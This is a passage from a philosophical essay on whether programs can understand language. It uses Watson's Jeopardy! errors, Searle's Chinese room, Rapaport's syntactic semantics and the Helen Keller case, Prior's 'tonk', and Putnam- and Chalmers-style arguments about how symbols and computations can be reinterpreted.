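"Extracting meaning" has two senses. It can mean turning a clue into a structure that different wordings share and that helps the program find an answer. Watson did this by operating on symbols, but Searle had no reason to deny it, since Schank's restaurant scripts had done much the same for stories. It can also mean grasping what the words are about. In that sense the conclusion does contradict Searle, but nothing in IBM's description shows that Watson grasped what the words were about.

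Watson's engineers had also done some of the work in advance. Because they understood English, they could write rules that treated different wordings alike, and during the match Watson only had to apply those rules. Their understanding partly explains why Watson's operations were the right ones for English. It doesn't prove that Watson understood nothing, since people also learn from teachers who already understand.

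### "Toronto" and "chemise"

Many viewers thought Watson's mistakes showed that it understood nothing. The New Atlantis (2011) collected examples shortly after the match, and another list, *watson on jeopardy game 2 errors* (2011), includes some of Watson's confidence scores.

| Category | What the clue asked for | Watson's first choice | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Cities | A city whose largest airport has the name of a World War II hero, and its second largest that of a battle | Toronto (14%) | Chicago |
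| Also on Your Computer Keys | A loose-fitting dress that hangs from the shoulders | Chemise (96%) | Shift |
| Also on Your Computer Keys | An abbreviation for Grand Prix racing | gpc (57%) | F1 |
| Also on Your Computer Keys | The proverbial place where the heart is | Home Is Where the Heart Is | Home |
| Olympic Oddities | The anatomical oddity of the gymnast George Eyser | Leg | He was missing a leg |

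We should be careful about what we infer from Watson's most famous mistake, "Toronto." It came in the final round, when contestants have to respond even if they would not normally have pressed the button. Watson's response was a guess between two weak candidates. It added five question marks, and its second choice, Chicago, had a confidence of 11 percent.

CIO Insight's *IBM's Watson Wins Jeopardy Match, Despite U.S. Geography Stumble* reports Ferrucci's explanation that Watson gave category titles little weight because on *Jeopardy!* they "only weakly suggest" the kind of answer expected. If the clue itself had included the words "U.S. city", Watson would have given American cities more weight. Ferrucci also thought the error might have arisen partly because several places in the United States are called Toronto and the Canadian Toronto has an American League baseball team.

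Eric Nyberg, who had worked on Watson with IBM since 2007, gave a different explanation, which Mind Matters (2019) quotes from a news report of the time. He said a person would have considered Toronto and rejected it because it is in Canada, but Watson didn't have that type of "comparative knowledge". In Ferrucci's explanation, Watson might have had the information that Toronto was the wrong type of city but given it too little weight, whereas in Nyberg's it couldn't make the comparison that would have excluded Toronto. We can't tell from the wrong answer alone which is right.

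Watson bet only $947 of its $36,681 on the final clue, which is better explained by its large lead than by awareness of its own uncertainty. Its nearest opponent, Rutter, had only $5,400. Discover's *Jeopardy, Day 2* quotes *New Scientist* as saying that Watson bet so little because it knew it was unsure of its answer. But contestants have to bet before they see the final clue, as IEEE Spectrum's *watson ai crushes humans in second round of jeopardy* explains, so Watson had seen only the category and had no answer to be unsure about. The 14 percent confidence in its eventual answer did reflect uncertainty, but it was a calculated score, which can be accurate whether or not the program understands what it is uncertain about.

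The "chemise" response, for which Watson's confidence was 96 percent, is more revealing. "Chemise" and "shift" are names for much the same kind of dress, so Watson had matched the description in the clue very well but failed to take account of the category. Someone who knew exactly what a chemise was, but had not heard the category, could have given the same response. The response therefore doesn't show, as HalfManHalfWit takes it to, that Watson didn't know what a chemise was. Jennings answered next and said "A", apparently thinking of an A-line skirt. He was also wrong, but "A" is on a keyboard.

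The category seems to have had little effect on Watson's answers, since its first choices for two other clues in the category were also not keys. If the meaning of a phrase lies in what the program does with it, as the operations view holds, and "on Your Computer Keys" hardly restricted the answers, then Watson had only part of the phrase's meaning. But this doesn't show that Watson also lacked the meaning of "dress" or "shoulders", which it used successfully. Anyone who thinks that meaning requires more than operations can't use the mistakes to show that this extra requirement was unmet, since correct answers wouldn't have shown that it was met.

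Some of the other mistakes had simpler causes. In one category, Jennings wrongly answered "the twenties" and Watson then answered "1920s", because it had no access to what the other players said. In response to a comment on its article, The New Atlantis says that the programmers could easily have added a rule to exclude an opponent's wrong answer. But such a rule would hardly have given Watson a grasp of meaning if it had none before, so a mistake that the rule could correct is weak evidence that a program understands nothing.

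People also make mistakes when they understand what they are talking about. Speech Technology (2011) points out that Watson had the right answer as its second choice in the final round, and that one turn of conversation could have cleared up the misunderstanding. The New Atlantis makes the stronger argument that anyone who knows about Toronto's airports also knows that the city isn't in the United States. A person considers facts about a city together, so one fact can rule out an answer that another suggests. Watson's separate scorers sometimes did this, as when dates ruled out Thoreau, but not reliably. Examining how Watson combined information therefore shows a real difference from people.

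### Verdicts on the match

Searle commented on the match in a February 2011 *Wall Street Journal* article headlined "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'". In the passages reproduced in the blog post *Just FYI*, he retells the Chinese room story, says that "symbols are not meanings," and concludes that Watson understands nothing, because it has no way to get from symbols to their meanings.

The headline is probably true, but it isn't relevant to whether Watson understood the clues. A child might understand a question perfectly and not know that answering it had won a prize. Searle's argument against Watson is the one he made in 1980. In the passages quoted, it doesn't depend on Watson's mistakes or the details of its design. Applying the argument to Watson doesn't strengthen it or give us any further reason to believe that nothing in the Chinese room understands Chinese.

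The New Atlantis reached a similar verdict from Watson's performance, concluding that Watson was nowhere near true understanding, either of the conscious human kind or of an unconscious, rule-based kind. It cited the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram's distinction between linguistic matching and linguistic understanding, and said that Watson didn't try to form a definite internal representation of whole sentences. That claim underestimates Watson's parser, which represented the grammatical and logical structure of a clue. But Watson could choose an answer without settling on one complete interpretation. If understanding a sentence requires such an interpretation, Watson often didn't understand its clues. However, people also often answer quiz questions after catching only a few words, so this requirement may be too strict.

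James Hendler, a computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, said in the report that Mind Matters quotes that a person working with Watson could get a better answer than Watson alone. The New Atlantis likewise suggested that a human player who could see Watson's list of candidate answers would be unbeatable, since most people could tell at once which ones made no sense. If so, people have an ability that Watson lacked, but it might be either a better version of what Watson's scorers did or a different kind of ability.

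In *Semiotic Systems, Computers, and the Mind*, Rapaport argues that cognition may be computable even if human brains don't work by computing. To the extent that it is computable, anything that carries out the right computations really thinks. On this view, the differences between Watson's methods and ours would not count against it. Whether it understood would depend on whether its computations were among those that make up understanding. Winning a quiz doesn't show that they were, because different computations can produce the same answers.

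### What the case can support

Searle's Chinese room argument already assumed perfect answers, so Watson's results could hardly refute his argument, and a better quiz program's score alone couldn't either.

Watson's success bears more directly on doubts about what programs can do. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began to argue that formal rules for manipulating symbols could not capture key features of human mental life. Watson showed that a machine could handle puns, allusions and a huge range of subjects well enough to beat champions, which many people would have thought impossible without human understanding. But Dreyfus was arguing more specifically against the assumption that understanding can be written down as explicit rules, and Watson's heavy reliance on learned weights gives that argument some support.

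The match therefore gives us reason to think that operations on symbols can do much of what people do by understanding language. To show that these operations also gave Watson's symbols meaning, a supporter of the operations view has to look at the operations themselves. In Watson, "poet" was connected to other words, to types of thing and to relations such as authorOf. If Watson grasped any part of the word's meaning, it presumably did so through connections like these, and the supporter has to explain why they would be enough.

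## Can links among a system's own symbols amount to meaning?

Rapaport holds that links among a system's own symbols can amount to meaning, and that our own understanding works the same way. He calls his theory syntactic semantics, and has defended it since the 1980s against Searle's premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. It combines three theses, about what thinkers have access to, what counts as syntax, and where understanding begins.

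### Bringing the world inside

According to the first thesis, a thinker has direct access only to internal representatives of things. When someone points to a tree and says "tree" to a child, the light from the tree and the sound of the word both become activity in the child's nerve cells, so the child connects one pattern of activity with another. A computer with a camera and a microphone would likewise connect one stored pattern with another.

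Rapaport (2000), in *How to Pass a Turing Test*, supports this with an experiment. If you look at a small light about ten feet away with one eye closed and then the other, the light appears in slightly different places, and if you cross your eyes, you can see both images at once. Since there is only one light, he concludes that what we see directly are images in our minds. Rapaport also points out that "unicorn" refers to nothing in the world, so its meaning for us must be something internal, and he prefers to treat "horse" the same way.

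Many philosophers would answer that we see the light itself, from two angles. But they can agree that a brain has to work with what its nerves deliver and a computer with what its sensors deliver, and the rest of the theory depends on little more than that.

The second thesis uses "syntax" more broadly than we have so far. Rapaport follows the philosopher Charles Morris, who in 1938 defined syntax as the study of relations among signs, and semantics as the study of relations between signs and the things they apply to. Let SYN be a set of words and SEM the set of their meanings. Pairing each word with its meaning relates members of one set to members of the other. *Computers Are Syntax All the Way Down* (Rapaport, 2018) combines the two sets into one, U = SYN ∪ SEM. The pairing is then a relation among members of a single set, so Rapaport counts it as syntactic. If the members of SEM are internal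 representatives, a program can handle the pairing as it handles any other relation among its symbols.

Combining the sets proves little by itself. We could also put the word "Boston" and the city of Boston into one set, and naming would then be "syntactic" too. Rapaport (2010), in *Yes, She Was!*, accepts this, saying that from God's perspective the relations between words and external things are both semantic and syntactic. But no program could act on the relation between a word and a city by its form, which is what Searle meant by syntax. Both ends of the relation would have to be in the program's memory, so the argument depends on the first thesis. The relation would then link two symbols, and that link seems to give the word "water" a meaning only if the other symbol is already about water.

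Rapaport's third thesis is meant to deal with this. We often understand one domain through another, as when we read rows of strokes as numbers. This helps only if we already understand numbers, perhaps through some further domain. The chain can't go on forever, so he argues that it must end in a domain that we understand through itself, by getting used to how its parts are related. He calls this syntactic understanding. His example is the catalogue numbers in American libraries. Nobody taught him their rules, but by using the numbers often he worked out that the first letter gives the subject and that a later letter is usually the author's initial.

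The argument shows that we must understand some domain without the help of another, but not that familiarity with the relations inside that domain is enough. The chain might instead end where symbols are connected with things in some other way. Even the library example involves going to the shelves and finding books. Rapaport answers that seeing the books only gave him more internal images to connect with the numbers.

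### A network, node by node

Rapaport's research group at Buffalo works with SNePS, a program that stores knowledge as a network, and gives the name Cassie to the artificial agent built with it. One of the simplest networks is in *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room* (Rapaport, 2007), an article about the deaf and blind American writer. It represents the belief that humans are mammals:

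```
m3!  --subclass-->    m1  --lex-->  humans
m3!  --superclass-->  m2  --lex-->  mammals
```

The nodes "humans" and "mammals" represent words. Node m1 represents the concept that "humans" expresses, and m2 the concept that "mammals" expresses. So far, the only information Cassie has about either concept is which word expresses it. Node m3 represents the proposition that the first class is part of the second. The exclamation mark shows that Cassie accepts the proposition. Without the mark, she would only be considering it.

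The labels on the arrows are for the programmers. The program treats arrows with different labels differently, but Cassie has no nodes for "subclass" or "superclass" and so can't have beliefs about them. Replacing the words "humans" and "mammals" with "b1" and "b2" wouldn't change the structure either. With so few nodes, nothing in the structure makes it about humans and mammals rather than squares and rectangles.

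Rapaport had much the same reaction to a SNePS network whose words were in Japanese. He says he could have manipulated it but felt like Searle in the room. He replies that Cassie has to understand other things *with* her network but doesn't have to understand the network itself, just as we don't have to understand the firing of our nerve cells. This is a good answer to anyone who expects to see the meaning by looking at the diagram, but it doesn't establish that the network gives Cassie any understanding. To establish that, he relies on what happens as the number of links grows.

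His best example is a program that worked out the meaning of an unfamiliar word. The researchers gave it a passage adapted from Thomas Malory's fifteenth-century tales of King Arthur, in which a white "brachet" runs into a hall, a knight picks it up and rides off with it, a lady complains that it is hers, and the brachet bays. They also gave the program background knowledge, including that people can pick up and carry only small things, that they want only valuable things, and that only hounds bay. In Rapaport's English paraphrase, the program defined a brachet as "a small, white, valuable dog (a hound) that can bite, bay, and hunt". The *Oxford English Dictionary* defines the word as "a kind of hound which hunts by scent".

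So links to other symbols can supply something very like a definition, and the program did not need to encounter a brachet. Most people learn the word in the same way. But the program built its definition from "dog", "small" and "white", which the researchers had supplied. If those words meant nothing to the program, "brachet" meant nothing to it either.

### Does every new belief change every meaning?

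Rapaport argues that any account of meaning that uses only relations within a network must be a version of conceptual role semantics. Block classified procedural semantics under the same view. For Cassie, the meaning of a node is essentially its location in the whole network, that is, its relations to all the other nodes.

Fodor and Lepore attacked theories of this kind in the early 1990s. Suppose Cassie learns that kiwis lay very large eggs. The new link changes the location of "kiwi", "egg", "bird" and everything connected with them. If location is meaning, all these words now mean something different. It is then hard to say that she has learned something new about kiwis, since "kiwi" no longer means quite what it did before. And because no two people have exactly the same beliefs, they would never mean the same thing by a word.

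One reply is to count only some of the links. Rapaport allows that for some purposes we should restrict a node's meaning to a suitable part of the network, which could give us something like a dictionary entry. The entry for "kiwi" would presumably include the fact that a kiwi is a bird but not the size of its eggs. But it is hard to find a principle for choosing which links to count, a problem Quine made famous in 1951. Cassie's network holds both facts simply as accepted propositions, and neither is marked as part of the definition.

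Other defenders say that meanings need only be similar, and that a new fact about eggs changes the meaning of "kiwi" very slightly. Fodor and Lepore objected that we can't measure how similar two networks are without first knowing which of their nodes correspond. If your "bird" also differs from mine, we can't use it as a fixed point for comparing what we mean by "kiwi".

In *What Did You Mean by That?*, Rapaport accepts that people's meanings differ and argues that they can negotiate. If I ask you where to find kiwis, and you send me to the fruit counter when I wanted the zoo, we will soon discover the misunderstanding and correct it. This explains how conversation can succeed without identical meanings, and it is probably true of much ordinary talk. But a child and a zoologist may have very different beliefs and still be talking about the same bird. An externalist can explain this by saying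 that both their words refer to kiwis. Negotiation helps them adjust their beliefs, but it doesn't explain why those beliefs are about the bird.

In Rapaport's theory, a node can represent a sensation instead of a word. "Red" gets its meaning partly from links to words such as "color" and "apple", but its link to a node for the sensation of redness is also crucial. Rapaport made this point in reply to the philosopher Neal Jahren, who had described the theory as if the links to other words were the only source of meaning. Links to sensation nodes give the network an internal counterpart of reference, and Rapaport uses Keller's story to show how a thinker might acquire such links.

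### Was Helen Keller in a Chinese room?

Helen Keller (1880–1968) lost her sight and hearing through illness before she was two. Shortly before her seventh birthday, a teacher named Anne Sullivan arrived and began spelling words into her hand. Keller soon learned to spell "doll", "pin" and "hat" back, but she later wrote that she was only "making my fingers go in monkey-like imitation" and didn't know that words existed. Several weeks later, Sullivan spelled "water" into one of her hands while water ran over the other, and Keller realized that the spelling was a name for the cool stuff she could feel. She went on to graduate from Radcliffe College and write three autobiographies.

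Rapaport regards those weeks of imitation as a real case of a Chinese room. Like Searle, Keller produced the right symbols without knowing what they meant. In Rapaport's account, she escaped by linking her internal representation of the spelling with her internal representation of water. She was already familiar with water, so it could serve as the thing named. Since both representations were patterns of activity in one brain, the link between them was syntactic in his sense. A computer could make the same kind of link, so he concludes that it could come to understand language as she did.

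The philosopher Jason Ford replied in *Helen Keller Was Never in a Chinese Room*. He objects that Rapaport and Searle mean different things by "syntax" and "semantics", so they could both be right. His more damaging objection is that Searle, inside the room, has no way to connect the Chinese symbols with any experience of what they stand for, whereas Keller could feel the water. Ford argues that we can't learn anything about computers from her case unless a computer's sensors give it experiences that already have meaning before the program processes them.

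Rapaport replies that Searle in the room must also receive sights, smells and textures, as in the robot reply. He denies that Searle could understand everything about hamburgers just by reading about them. This concedes a good deal, because Keller's case then supports at most a claim about computers with sensors, and Searle's original room had only text.

Searle had already answered the robot reply by saying that signals from a camera are only more symbols. Rapaport agrees, but he thinks this supports his own view. He argues that our senses also give us only more symbols, and we understand, so more symbols must be enough. He also asks what could make an experience "meaningful" before a thinker connects it with anything else. He thinks Searle's appeal to the brain's biological powers doesn't help, because Searle identifies these only as the powers that produce understanding.

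The complaint about Searle is fair. But Rapaport's own inference works only if the patterns in Keller's brain produced her understanding purely through their relations to one another. Real water caused those patterns, and Keller felt the cold, so Rapaport would have to show that neither fact contributed to her understanding. He does say that the water's role in causing the patterns has no bearing on how she interpreted the word. He likewise sees no important difference between an agent in a real environment and a deluded agent whose whole environment is internal. That may be true of how things seem to the agent, but it is much less plausible as a claim about what the agent's words refer to.

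In *Computers Aren't Syntax All the Way Down*, the cognitive scientist Cem Bozşahin (2018) asks how Keller, if only formal symbols could reach her, knew that the event in one hand was the meaning of the event in the other, when both were sensations. He thinks she must already have had the idea that one thing can stand for another, either because it is inborn or because she had spoken her first words, including "water", before her illness. He notes that when Sullivan spelled "doll" and gave her a new doll, she was confused because it wasn't her usual one. On his interpretation, she had taken the spelling as a label for one particular doll, and her discovery was that a word could apply more generally.

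Rapaport answers that only nerve signals, not water, entered the "room", and that the water signals were both syntax and semantics. They counted as the meaning because of the role they played. The roles can also be reversed. As a boy in New York City, Rapaport knew rabbits only from the word and some pictures, which were his "content". He encountered a real rabbit much later.

Rapaport's answer explains what makes a name different from its meaning, but it doesn't explain how Keller came to treat the two sensations differently, which is what Bozşahin asked. If Bozşahin is right, Keller's experience at the pump revived or extended an ability she already had, and a computer would need to get that ability from somewhere. That ability might still be an ability to process symbols in a certain way, so Bozşahin's point doesn't refute Rapaport's theory.

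Bozşahin also argues that computers can't be syntactic "all the way down". However many times a compiler translates a program, the machine must eventually carry out an instruction. Even a Turing machine has basic actions, such as moving along its tape. Rapaport replies that the lowest level is still syntax, which we can understand only through its relations to the rest of the system. They are partly talking about different things. Bozşahin is right that a machine must act and not just translate. But although moving along a tape gives an instruction an operational semantics, it doesn't make any symbol refer to water.

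### The meaning of "and"

Words like "water" are a hard case for the theory because there is something in the world for them to refer to. The theory suits logical words like "and" much better. Nobody expects "and" to refer to an object, and we can list the inferences that matter to its meaning, so that meaning needn't change with every new belief. Rapaport's clearest example of understanding a domain through itself is a deductive system that we understand through its proofs.

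In the 1930s the German logician Gerhard Gentzen gave each logical word rules for introducing it into a proof and rules for eliminating it. He suggested that the introduction rules serve as a kind of definition, and that the elimination rules follow from them. The table gives the rules for "and", along with those for an invented word, "tonk".

| Word | Introduction rule | Elimination rule |
|---|---|---|
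| and | From A together with B, infer "A and B" | From "A and B", infer A, and likewise infer B |
| tonk | From A, infer "A tonk B" | From "A tonk B", infer B |

If someone reasons with "and" in exactly this way, it is hard to see what else they would need to learn about the word. We can also prove that the rules determine when an "and" sentence is true, provided that every sentence is either true or false and the rules never lead from truth to falsehood. If A and B are both true, the introduction rule guarantees that "A and B" is true. If A is false, "A and B" can't be true, because the elimination rule would then take us from a truth to the false sentence A. The same goes for B. So the rules exclude every interpretation of "and" except the one that makes "A and B" true when, and only when, both parts are true.

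### Tonk

The logician Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk" in *The Runabout Inference-Ticket* (1960) to make fun of the idea that rules can give a word its meaning. Tonk's introduction rule lets us infer "Grass is green tonk the Moon is made of cheese" from "Grass is green". Its elimination rule then lets us infer that the Moon is made of cheese. Together, the two rules let us infer any statement from any other. Prior concluded that a word must have a meaning before we can say which inferences are valid for it.

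If we try to work out when a "tonk" sentence is true, as we did for "and", we get a contradiction. When A is true and B is false, the introduction rule requires "A tonk B" to be true and the elimination rule requires it to be false.

Nuel Belnap replied in *Tonk, Plonk and Plink* (1962) that rules can define a word, but only if adding them to a language doesn't change what follows from what among sentences that lack the word. "Tonk" fails because it lets us derive a claim about the Moon from one about grass. "And" passes because we need both A and B to introduce "A and B", so eliminating it gives us nothing we didn't already have.

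Belnap also asked whether the rules pick out just one role. Suppose the only rule for "plonk" is that we may infer "A plonk B" from B. Both "A or B" and "if A then B" obey that rule, so the rule doesn't determine which of them "plonk" means, if either. The rules for "and" do pick out one role. If you write "and" and I write "&", and both signs obey the rules in the table, we can derive "A & B" from "A and B" by inferring A and B separately and then joining them with "&". We can derive "A and B" from "A & B" in the same way.

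Belnap's reply fits Rapaport's theory well because both of Belnap's tests concern what we can derive from what, without reference to truth or anything outside the system. Whether a word passes also depends on the rules the language already has, so even "and" gets its role partly from the rest of the system. Prior showed that some sets of rules fail to give a word a coherent meaning, but he didn't show that all of them do.

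### What the rules leave open

Rudolf Carnap showed in *Formalization of Logic* (1943) that the usual rules of inference settle when sentences with "and" are true, but not when sentences with "or" or "not" are true.

We could count a sentence as true if the rules of logic can prove it without premises, and false otherwise. "It is raining" and "It is not raining" would then both be false, since logic can prove neither. But "It is raining or it is not raining" would be true, because logic can prove it. So an "or" sentence can be true when both its parts are false, and a sentence and its negation can both be false. Yet the rules never lead from truth to falsehood under this interpretation, because whatever follows from provable sentences is itself provable. Someone could therefore obey all the usual rules while using "or" and "not" in this peculiar way. Carnap also found that the rules allow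 an interpretation in which every sentence is true, including contradictions.

We can exclude these interpretations by adding rules for rejecting sentences to the rules for accepting them, as the logician Timothy Smiley proposed in 1996. For example, anyone who rejects A and rejects B must also reject "A or B". If we reject exactly the false sentences, this rule prevents an "or" sentence with two false parts from being true. Supporters of the operations view can welcome the proposal, since a program can answer "no". But they have to assume that the program answers "no" to exactly the false sentences, just as we assumed in our argument about "and" that accepted inferences preserve truth.

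Alternatively, we can require that the truth of a compound sentence depend only on the truth of its parts, and that at least one sentence be false. Carnap's first example breaks the first requirement, because "It is raining or it is not raining" is true and "It is raining or it is snowing" is false, even though all their parts are false. This solution also works, but we impose it on interpretations from outside, and it is not a rule that the reasoner follows.

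With modest help, then, links among symbols can fix the meanings of the basic logical words, partly because there are so few candidates. The truth of a compound sentence can depend on the truth of its two parts in only sixteen ways, and the rules for "and" exclude fifteen of them. But "water" could refer to anything in the world, and a reasoner could follow the rules for "and" perfectly without excluding any of those possibilities.

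## Can the same operations be about different things?

The main objection to the operations view is that one set of operations can fit several subjects equally well. If a program's operations fit both cars and savings accounts, something else must determine which of them its symbols are about. In *Downloading Your Consciousness Just Before Death*, HalfManHalfWit makes the objection with an imaginary box so small that we can check everything it does.

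### A box with four switches

The box has two pairs of switches and a row of three lamps. We can write 1 for a switch that is up or a lamp that is lit, and 0 for a switch that is down or a lamp that is dark, and then read each group as a binary number. The places in a three-digit binary number are worth 4, 2 and 1. When someone sets the switches to 10 and 01, the lamps show 011, which we read as 2 + 1 = 3. The lamps give the right sum for all sixteen settings of the switches, so the box looks like a small adding machine.

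A second user reads binary numbers with the ones place on the left. A third reads them in the usual order but takes "up" and "lit" to be 0, and "down" and "dark" to be 1. All three users see the same event.

| Reading | First pair (up, down) | Second pair (down, up) | Lamps (dark, lit, lit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 10 = 2 | 01 = 1 | 011 = 3 |
| From the other end | 01 = 1 | 10 = 2 | 110 = 6 |
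| 0 and 1 swapped | 01 = 1 | 10 = 2 | 100 = 4 |

The third user's result is always *a* + *b* + 1, where *a* and *b* are the numbers that user reads from the switches. Swapping every 0 and 1 turns a two-digit binary number *n* into 3 − *n*, and a three-digit one into 7 − *n*. The first user therefore reads the same switches as 3 − *a* and 3 − *b*, and the lamps as their sum, 6 − *a* − *b*. The third user reads those lamps as 7 − (6 − *a* − *b*), which is *a* + *b* + 1.

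The second user's function has no such simple formula. It gives 2 for 0 and 1, but 1 for 1 and 1. Still, it gives exactly one answer for each pair of numbers, so it is a function. Each user could rely on the box for years without finding a mistake. If we allow any one-to-one pairing of the switch patterns with the numbers 0 to 3, and of the lamp patterns with 0 to 7, there are 967,680 ways to read the box, even when both pairs of switches use the same code.

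HalfManHalfWit returned to the box in a later thread, *Why Consciousness is not Computation*, to present an article published in the journal *Minds and Machines*. One reader objected that if nobody could tell, even in principle, which function the box computes, then the functions are the same. They are different functions, since *a* + *b* and *a* + *b* + 1 never give the same result. But the reader could still say that the box does only one thing, whatever we call it, which leaves the question of whether that thing is adding.

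### Attaching a printer

wolfpup's answer is to replace the human user with more machinery. A scanner reads an addition problem from a sheet of paper, a computer sets the switches and reads the lamps, and a printer writes the answer on another sheet. This is just what HalfManHalfWit does with the box, so wolfpup concludes that the whole system computes addition and nothing else.

HalfManHalfWit replies that the printer produces the numeral "3", which is a mark on paper, not the number three. "III" is a different mark for the same number. One mark can also have different meanings. For example, "gift" means a present in English and poison in German. Someone who had learned different digits, so that "2" named one, "1" named two and "3" named six, would read the printed sheets as meaning that one and two give six.

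The printer does help narrow the possible readings, however. When the second user worked with the box alone, the switch pattern 11 meant three and the lamp pattern 011 meant six. The new machine writes both as "3", so to keep the second user's reading, we would have to take "3" to mean three on the question sheet and six on the answer sheet. If we insist that a numeral mean the same thing on both sheets, we exclude this reading, and the *a* + *b* + 1 reading for the same reason.

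But we don't exclude every other reading. Let "0" name one, "1" name two, "2" name four and "3" name eight, so that each numeral *n* names 2ⁿ. The machine takes in "2" and "1" and prints "3", which now means that 4 × 2 = 8. On this reading, the machine multiplies, and it will be right every time because 2ᵐ × 2ⁿ = 2ᵐ⁺ⁿ. Slide rules work on the same principle, since their users multiply numbers by adding lengths.

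The stroke system described at the beginning has the same ambiguity. Reading "+" as multiplication failed there only because we kept the usual value of each row of strokes. If a row of *n* strokes stands for 2ⁿ and an empty place stands for 1, then "|| + |" stands for 4 × 2, "|||" stands for 8, and neither rule ever gives a wrong answer.

Attaching another program doesn't help either. It could print "The sum is three" beside the answer, but "sum" and "three" would be further strings for us to interpret, and a reader who took "sum" to mean product would find nothing wrong. HalfManHalfWit adds that a bigger box, with more switches and lamps, would have more possible readings.

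wolfpup complains that no device could ever pass this test, because whatever it displays, someone can always ask what the display means. The complaint is fair as a description of the test. But it supports HalfManHalfWit's point if the operations view is supposed to get meaning from operations on symbols and nothing else. wolfpup also suggests a robot that acts on things instead of displaying numerals, which would add a connection with the world to the operations.

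### A war, a game of chess and a car

Fodor's example of the war and the chess game applies the same idea to whole programs. Suppose one programmer writes a war simulation, another writes a chess program, and the two compile to exactly the same machine instructions and data. A computer would go through the same steps running either program, even though the same byte might stand for a tank battalion in one and a knight in the other. The simulated war would have to be a strange one, fought over sixty-four districts by units that move like chess pieces, but it is possible.

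The operations view works well for chess, because a knight is more or less whatever moves as a knight does. Fodor's example doesn't refute this, since a supporter can say that the program plays chess in both cases and that one of its users also happens to be thinking about a war. But a battalion consists of soldiers in a particular place, not just whatever moves in a certain way, and the operations that make the byte a good knight don't connect it with those soldiers.

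The two-byte car simulation in *Downloading Your Consciousness Just Before Death* is even easier to reinterpret. Suppose the first byte records the car's position, the second records its speed, and the program adds the second to the first at each step. The same program could describe a savings account with a regular deposit, or a tank filling with water. If the programmer adds bytes for steering, fuel and the shape of the bodywork, the program will soon stop fitting a savings account, but it could still fit a full-size car, an exact scale model or a car that never existed.

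### Exchanging the objects

The philosopher Hilary Putnam drew attention to a general result of this kind in 1981. In any interpretation of a language, we can swap the objects among themselves however we like, and change what the names refer to and what the predicates apply to in the same way, without changing which sentences are true or false.

In an example with three objects, the names "v", "e" and "m" first refer to Venus, the Earth and Mars. "Moon" applies to planets that have a moon, and "Closer" to pairs in which the first planet is closer to the Sun than the second. We then replace Venus with the Earth, the Earth with Mars, and Mars with Venus.

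| Symbol | First interpretation | Second interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| v | Venus | The Earth |
| e | The Earth | Mars |
| m | Mars | Venus |
| Moon | The Earth, Mars | Mars, Venus |
| Closer | Venus–Earth, Venus–Mars, Earth–Mars | Earth–Mars, Earth–Venus, Mars–Venus |

"Moon(e)" is true under the first interpretation because the Earth has a moon. Under the second, "e" refers to Mars and "Moon" applies to Mars and Venus, so the sentence is also true. "Moon(v)" is false under both. Longer sentences also have the same truth value under both interpretations. "For everything that is Moon, something is Closer than it" is true because of Venus under the first interpretation and because of the Earth under the second.

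This is because if we move an object and also move every set it belongs to, the object still belongs to the same sets as before. So each basic sentence keeps its truth value, and so do all the sentences we build from basic ones with "and", "not", "every" and "some". Adding the sentence "'v' refers to Venus" doesn't fix the problem, because "refers to" is one more predicate, which we can adjust like the others. An actual causal link between the symbol and the planet would be a different kind of remedy, since it is not a sentence.

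For the operations view, this means that even if a system accepted every true sentence about the planets and inferred only what follows from them, that would not settle which planet "v" refers to. The system's operations depend on the forms of the sentences, and the exchange does not change those forms.

HalfManHalfWit uses a related result by the mathematician Max Newman, which lets us replace the objects altogether. Suppose the books on a shelf are ordered by thickness, and your maternal ancestors by descent. If *Moby-Dick* stands for Delilah and *The Old Man and the Sea* for Ethel, you can tell that Delilah is Ethel's ancestor because *Moby-Dick* is thicker. But the same books could represent your neighbours' ages just as well. Newman showed that if we specify only the structure of some relations, and not which relations they are, we say little more about the things related than how many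 there must be.

The second interpretation of "Moon" seems artificial. "Has a moon" names a property that astronomers care about, while "is Mars or Venus" looks like a list we made up to get the right answers. This is a good reason to prefer the first interpretation, but the reason isn't one of the system's operations. It also doesn't apply to every alternative interpretation, since multiplying powers of two is no more artificial than adding.

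### Can a wall run a word processor?

In the examples so far, definite operations were being carried out, and the dispute was about how to interpret them. Searle made a much stronger claim in a March 1990 address to the American Philosophical Association in Los Angeles. He said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word-processing program, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same structure as the program. A large enough wall would be running every program, including any that a brain runs. We would then learn nothing about the brain by calling it a computer.

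Searle thought this followed from a deeper fact, which is that the 0s and 1s people use to define computers are not physically inside them. Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, describes circuits in which 4 volts counts as 1 and 7 volts as 0, and Searle emphasizes that this is only a convention. Suppose a circuit has two inputs and outputs 4 volts only when both inputs are at 4 volts. If 4 volts counts as 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the circuit is an AND gate. If 4 volts counts as 0, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the same circuit is an OR gate.

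Searle's Chinese room argument was supposed to show that syntax doesn't produce semantics. His new argument was that physics doesn't produce syntax either, because a physical state counts as a symbol only if someone treats it as one. He admitted he should have seen this ten years earlier.

Putnam had argued for a similar claim in 1988, in more detail. Chalmers sets out the proof in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). The example is a rock during the seven minutes after noon. Because outside influences such as gravity and radiation keep changing, the rock is never in exactly the same total state twice. We can call its states in successive minutes *s*₁ to *s*₇. Suppose a simple machine alternates between two states, A and B. We define *a* as being in *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇, and *b* as being in *s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆. During the seven minutes, the rock passes through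 *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, just as the machine passes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. With different definitions, the rock would match any other machine with a finite number of states and no inputs.

Chalmers answers that the rock matches only a record of one run. A machine that alternates between A and B does so reliably, but slightly different weather might have put the rock into a state that is neither *a* nor *b*. The machine may also have a rule that takes it from state C to state D. Even if C never comes up, anything that runs the program has to be built so that it would go into D if it were in C. Putnam's method doesn't establish what the rock would have done in such a case.

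Chalmers goes on to show that this reply isn't enough by itself. Suppose the rock contains a clock, meaning something that reliably passes through a series of states, and a dial, meaning something that stays wherever it is set. We can use the clock to make the steps reliable, and the other dial settings to cover the states that never came up. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore runs every program that takes no inputs. Chalmers accepts this and concludes that such programs are too trivial to describe a mind, because each of their states can lead to only one next state. A wind-up toy or a videotape of someone's life could go through the right sequence too.

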